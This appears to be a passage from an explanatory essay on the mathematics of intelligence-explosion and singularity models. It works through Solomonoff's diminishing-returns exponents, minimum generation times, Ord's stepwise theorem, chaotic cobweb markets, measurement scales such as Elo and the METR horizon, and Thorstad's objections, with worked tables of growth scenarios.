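Only five of the eleven rows describe an infinity. The closeness of two of their dates, 2052 and 2053, is weak support for either, because a slightly different ratio would have moved Hawkins's date by decades. The other models are also sensitive to their assumptions, and changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most.

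### The growth exponent

The equations X′ = X and X′ = X^1.01 have almost the same exponent. In the table, both start at 1.

| Time | X′ = X | X′ = X^1.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 169 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 37,600 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 240 million |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | infinite | |

If X initially grows by 3% a year, one unit of time in the table is 33 years. With an exponent of 1.01, the growth rate rises only to 3.16% after five units, or 167 years, and to 3.33% after 333 years. An ordinary recession changes yearly growth by far more, so no one could tell from economic records which equation was right. In their 2003 discussion, Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that historical data could not distinguish such cases.

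### Diminishing returns

Solomonoff assumed that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, C, however many there are and however cheap computing has already become. The crowding exponent λ and the difficulty exponent ν relax both assumptions:

C′ = Rx

(ln x)′ = AC^λx^(−ν)

Here x is again computing power per dollar and R is yearly spending on machine researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. If ν is above 0, each improvement in x makes the next one harder. Solomonoff's original model has λ = 1 and ν = 0.

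Since (ln x)′ is x′/x, the second equation is the same as x′ = AC^λx^(1 − ν). Dividing this by the first equation eliminates time:

dx/dC = (A/R)C^λx^(−ν)

Moving x^ν to the left and integrating gives

x^(1 + ν)/(1 + ν) = (A/R)C^(1 + λ)/(1 + λ) + constant

Once C is large, the constant no longer matters and x is proportional to C^((1 + λ)/(1 + ν)). Putting this into C′ = Rx gives

C′ ∝ C^((1 + λ)/(1 + ν))

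The research community becomes infinite in finite time only if the exponent is above 1, which requires λ > ν. The next table uses Solomonoff's middle level of spending, R = 0.1.

| λ | ν | Exponent of C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Infinite after 11 years |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Infinite after 18 years |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.2 | Infinite after 39 years |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.03 | Infinite after 205 years |
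| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Exponential growth, eventually 14% a year |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Growth at a falling percentage rate |

The community grows to 100 times its starting size in 31 years with ν = 0.45 and in 34 years with ν = 0.5. That difference would be hard to attribute to ν at the time, but of these two communities, only the one with ν = 0.45 ever becomes infinite.

Recent work on AI research has arrived at the same condition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI systems do research as well as people and A measures how efficiently their software uses computers. If A doubles, the same hardware can do twice as much research, so research labour is proportional to A. Putting this into Jones's research equation, with hardware held constant, gives

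A′ ∝ A^(1 + λ − ν)

which again blows up only if λ > ν. Ord notes that Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same move much earlier, with hardware in place of software. He calls the result a labour explosion, since the amount of research labour grows without the researchers becoming more intelligent. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on increasing their intelligence.

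### A minimum generation time

Solomonoff's doubling times of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings happen as before and bring the level to 16 after three years and nine months. From then on, the level grows exponentially, doubling every three months and so multiplying by 16 every year.

| Shortest possible doubling | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
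|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | none | none |
| 1.5 months | 64 | 4.2 million | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| 3 months | 32 | 8,192 | 540 million |
| 1 year | 8 | 32 | 512 |

Any minimum removes the infinity, but the length of the minimum makes an enormous difference to the level in year 10.

Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a minimum. Feedback loops in AI research vary greatly in length. Developing a successor to the machines that print the finest chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of the system, and Ord expects scaffold improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. In a proposal by Eth and Davidson (2025), AI systems keep making training faster, so each generation arrives sooner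 than the last. Ord expects the generation time to reach a limit there too.

He therefore considers a four-phase path plausible. Progress is exponential while people do the research. It becomes superexponential as AI shortens the generation time, then exponential again, at a much higher rate, once that time reaches its minimum. Finally, it slows as the system approaches a ceiling. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data could set this ceiling well below the highest possible intelligence.

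### Ord's theorem

In a differential equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the next. Ord argues that real feedback involves a delay. He compares it to a microphone 30 metres from its speaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

If Aₙ is the level after n rounds, the stepwise equation is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

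If improvement happens in rounds, each adding f(A) to the current level A, then with f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10^13. This growth is double exponential, but the level is finite after every round, whereas the corresponding differential equation, A′ = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time. The stepwise version stays finite even with f(A) = e^A, because a finite number of finite additions always has a finite sum. The solution of a differential equation also stays finite if each improvement takes effect after a fixed delay.

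A blow-up is possible only if the rounds themselves get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the amount that it adds to A. Ord's theorem is that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if

- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite.

He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. If the lengths of the rounds have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains in A have a finite sum, A never exceeds a fixed level. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before then.

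A singularity requires A to grow without bound and the rounds to take a finite total time. Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite sum. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This leads to a singularity, because the total time is finite and A still grows without bound.

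If A starts at 1, the path without a singularity passes 10^619 in its fourth round, a little over two years after the start, while the path with a singularity gains only about 516 in a century and then becomes infinite seven months later. Whether a path contains a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it grows over any period people would care about.

Shrinking doubling times don't produce a singularity if the Zeno condition fails. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42 and so on, the doubling time falls towards zero even if every round takes three months. A reaches 10^13 in 18 months, but there is no singularity. Ord concludes that superexponential growth without a singularity is the default once feedback takes time, although it is a narrow special case among differential equations. He does not find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster at every stage,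 each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

The theorem is sound, but research does not divide neatly into rounds. Teams work in parallel and use one another's results before any of them has finished. This makes Tₙ hard to measure, but the model still has no singularity if every kind of feedback has some minimum delay.

### Chaotic prices

Updating a model in rounds can also make it unpredictable without making anything grow. In a 2006 chapter, Kay Hamacher objected that the equations of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil ignored competition, coordination problems and the allocation of resources. According to Sandberg, Hamacher used a cobweb model instead, in which a market sets price and quantity in turn:

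pₜ₊₁ = D(qₜ)

qₜ₊₁ = S⁻¹(pₜ₊₁)

D(q) is the price buyers will pay when the quantity on sale is q, and S(q) is the price at which producers will supply q. Depending on the two curves, the market can settle down, repeat a cycle or behave chaotically.

Suppose, for example, that a communication device becomes more useful as more people own one, until nearly everyone has it. Let q be the quantity as a fraction of the largest possible quantity, and let D(q) = 4q(1 − q) and S(q) = q. The quantity in each round is then 4q(1 − q), where q is the quantity in the round before, and it always stays between 0 and 1. Starting quantities of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.088 and 0.069 after five rounds, and to 0.04 and 0.62 after ten.

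In this example, a small error roughly doubles each round on average, so measuring the starting quantity a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about ten rounds. This is a singularity in the sense of a prediction horizon (meaning E), but it arises without accelerating technology. Hamacher found that such a horizon became more likely as he varied the model to imitate new products replacing old ones.

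Chaos requires an unusual market, however. If buyers always pay less when more is on sale, and producers always supply more when the price is higher, the quantity can settle, alternate between two levels or swing more and more widely, but it cannot become chaotic. The example produces chaos because buyers at first pay more as the product spreads. Sandberg's summary gives no evidence that technology markets have this property.

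### The choice of measure

Hutter's chess example showed that a change of scale can turn steady progress into a singularity. Ord works out which changes can do this. He calls two measures similar if one grows without limit whenever the other does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one becomes infinite on a certain date, so does the other. A score that can never exceed 100% is not similar to a quantity without an upper limit, so a singularity can appear on one scale but not the other.

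Whether growth is superexponential depends on the scale used, even when the measures are similar. If A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly, and if A grows double exponentially, log A grows only exponentially. Chess ratings are an example, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points to odds of 100 to 1. A program that gains the same number of points every year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

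Ord applies this to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of the tasks a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take skilled people. It could become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the kind of task METR uses, but the system might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or at creative work. Ord notes that METR's current tasks cannot measure horizons longer than 16 hours, so in practice METR would run out of long enough tasks first.

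Unlimited computing power might not help with everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance could level off on other problems.

### Why local measurements cannot settle the matter

A test for a blow-up has to cover every level of capability up to infinity, but researchers can measure returns only over the range that AI has already passed through. If they found that a 1% rise in capability speeds up progress by 1.2%, Ord would count this as some evidence for an explosion, but the returns could later fall below the 1% threshold. A result of 0.8% would not rule out an explosion either, because the returns could later rise above the threshold.

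Rising growth rates don't prove that a measure will become infinite in finite time. If a measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and this pattern continued, it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. This growth is superexponential, but the measure stays finite at every time t. Measurements near the threshold are also too noisy to show which side a system is on. Ord suggests collecting other evidence, such as how the returns are changing and how far generation times can fall. Governments might require AI developers to report the generation times of their main training runs and of the reinforcement learning that follows.

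The philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2010, argued that the small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person had led to a large difference in the machines they designed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), fellow philosopher David Thorstad calls this argument "local rather than global". It describes one moment early in computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and does not show that later improvements would bring equally large returns.

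Ord's reasoning implies that local evidence can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict one, because they claim that very fast growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

### Thorstad's objection and a reply

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues that good ideas become harder to find as research goes on. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chips continued to follow Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but only because research effort rose enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in its productivity.

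These figures are good evidence that ν is above 0. For a blow-up, however, the question is whether ν is above λ, and the chip figures suggest that it is not. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity by about three million. To keep the growth rate, AC^λx^(−ν), constant while effort rises 18 times and x rises three million times, the exponents must satisfy

18^λ = (3,000,000)^ν

so ν is about 0.19λ. If ν is 0.2 and λ is 1, the blow-up in Solomonoff's middle case comes after 15 years instead of 11. If ν is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, it comes after 23 years.

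If the number of researchers grows with the technology, ideas can therefore get much harder to find without preventing a blow-up. Human researchers do not multiply in this way, so the same figures are compatible with the steady progress of the past. However, the estimate comes from about 21 doublings of chip capacity, and ν may not stay as low over the next 21. Thorstad points out that the most advanced transistors were already only about ten atoms wide.

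The chip figures also affect his criticism of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculates how fast a machine's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort spent on it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence. If effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence, I, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and recalcitrance of 1/I gives hyperbolic growth. Bostrom inferred the value 1/I from Moore's law by assuming that human effort had been roughly constant.

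Thorstad replies that the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each unit of capacity. If the doubling time was steady, chips gained about three million times as many units of capacity a year in 2014 as in 1971, for 18 times the effort. The effort per unit therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. This decline is somewhat slower than 1/I, but fast enough for hyperbolic growth if effort rises in proportion to capacity.

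Thorstad's stronger objection is that growth in computing capacity is not the same as growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Ord's point about Elo weakens the evidence from chess and Go, where the researchers measured progress in ratings, but it doesn't address the other examples. The calculation with λ and ν, which assumes only that more computing power supports more researchers of the same ability, doesn't address them either.

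He also argues that a single bottleneck, such as mining, energy supply or factory construction, can slow all self-improvement. This implies a minimum generation time, which is a good argument against a singularity but a weaker one against fast growth, as the table of minimum doubling times shows. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent philosophical criticism, takes a similar middle position. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but calls it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to affect safety.

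### Estimates for AI research

Chips are only one part of AI progress. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates three growth factors from the past decade or longer.

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 3 times |
| Effective compute (all three multiplied) | about 11 times, rounded down to 10 |

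By some estimates, algorithmic efficiency grows as much as sixfold a year. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and they expect obstacles to turn the growth curve into an S-shape long before any singularity. They add that nobody knows when this will happen to AI research done by AI, because such automation has only just begun.

A constant growth factor is not enough to determine λ or ν. The calculation for chips also used the growth in research effort, and for AI software the result depends on what counts as effort. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the threefold gain in efficiency.

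Suppose, as an invented example, that each year the number of AI researchers grew by 30% and the computing power available for their experiments grew fourfold. If only researchers matter, ν is about 0.24λ, and automating their work leads to a blow-up. If researchers and experiments matter equally, so that effort is the square root of their product, ν is 0.75λ. In that case, if AI systems supply more researchers but the computing power for experiments stays fixed, there is no blow-up, because research labour has an exponent of only 0.5λ, which is below ν.

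The same growth record can therefore support either result. To choose between them, researchers would need to know how far additional thinking can replace additional experiments. They could, for example, vary the number of researchers and the computing budget separately across groups and measure each group's progress.

### How far small increasing returns can go

Even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, which Sandberg called the "most solid finding" of his survey. With the power law, the time to a blow-up is 1/(r₀(φ − 1)), where r₀ is the initial growth rate, so the effect of a small increase in φ depends on r₀.

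| Initial growth | φ = 1.01 | φ = 1.1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 3,300 years | 330 years | 67 years |
| 30% a year | 330 years | 33 years | 7 years |
| Tenfold a year | 43 years | 4 years | 10 months |

For an economy growing at 3% a year, small increasing returns would make little difference for centuries. They matter much sooner for something that grows tenfold a year, like effective compute, but that growth is already radical, since it would multiply the quantity ten-thousandfold in four years even without increasing returns.

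Sandberg's finding holds for the equations if the returns persist and growth has enough time or starts fast enough. He acknowledged that the "real issue" was whether models closely tied to reality would behave this way. Diminishing returns with ν above λ can prevent acceleration, and a one-year minimum on doubling times makes growth much less dramatic. But his result does not depend on a singularity, since growth can also be extremely fast in Ord's stepwise models.

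He suggested that people could detect accelerating change early by looking for feedback loops with increasing returns. They would also need to measure how long each loop takes and whether its returns are falling, because two loops with the same returns today could lead to very different growth.
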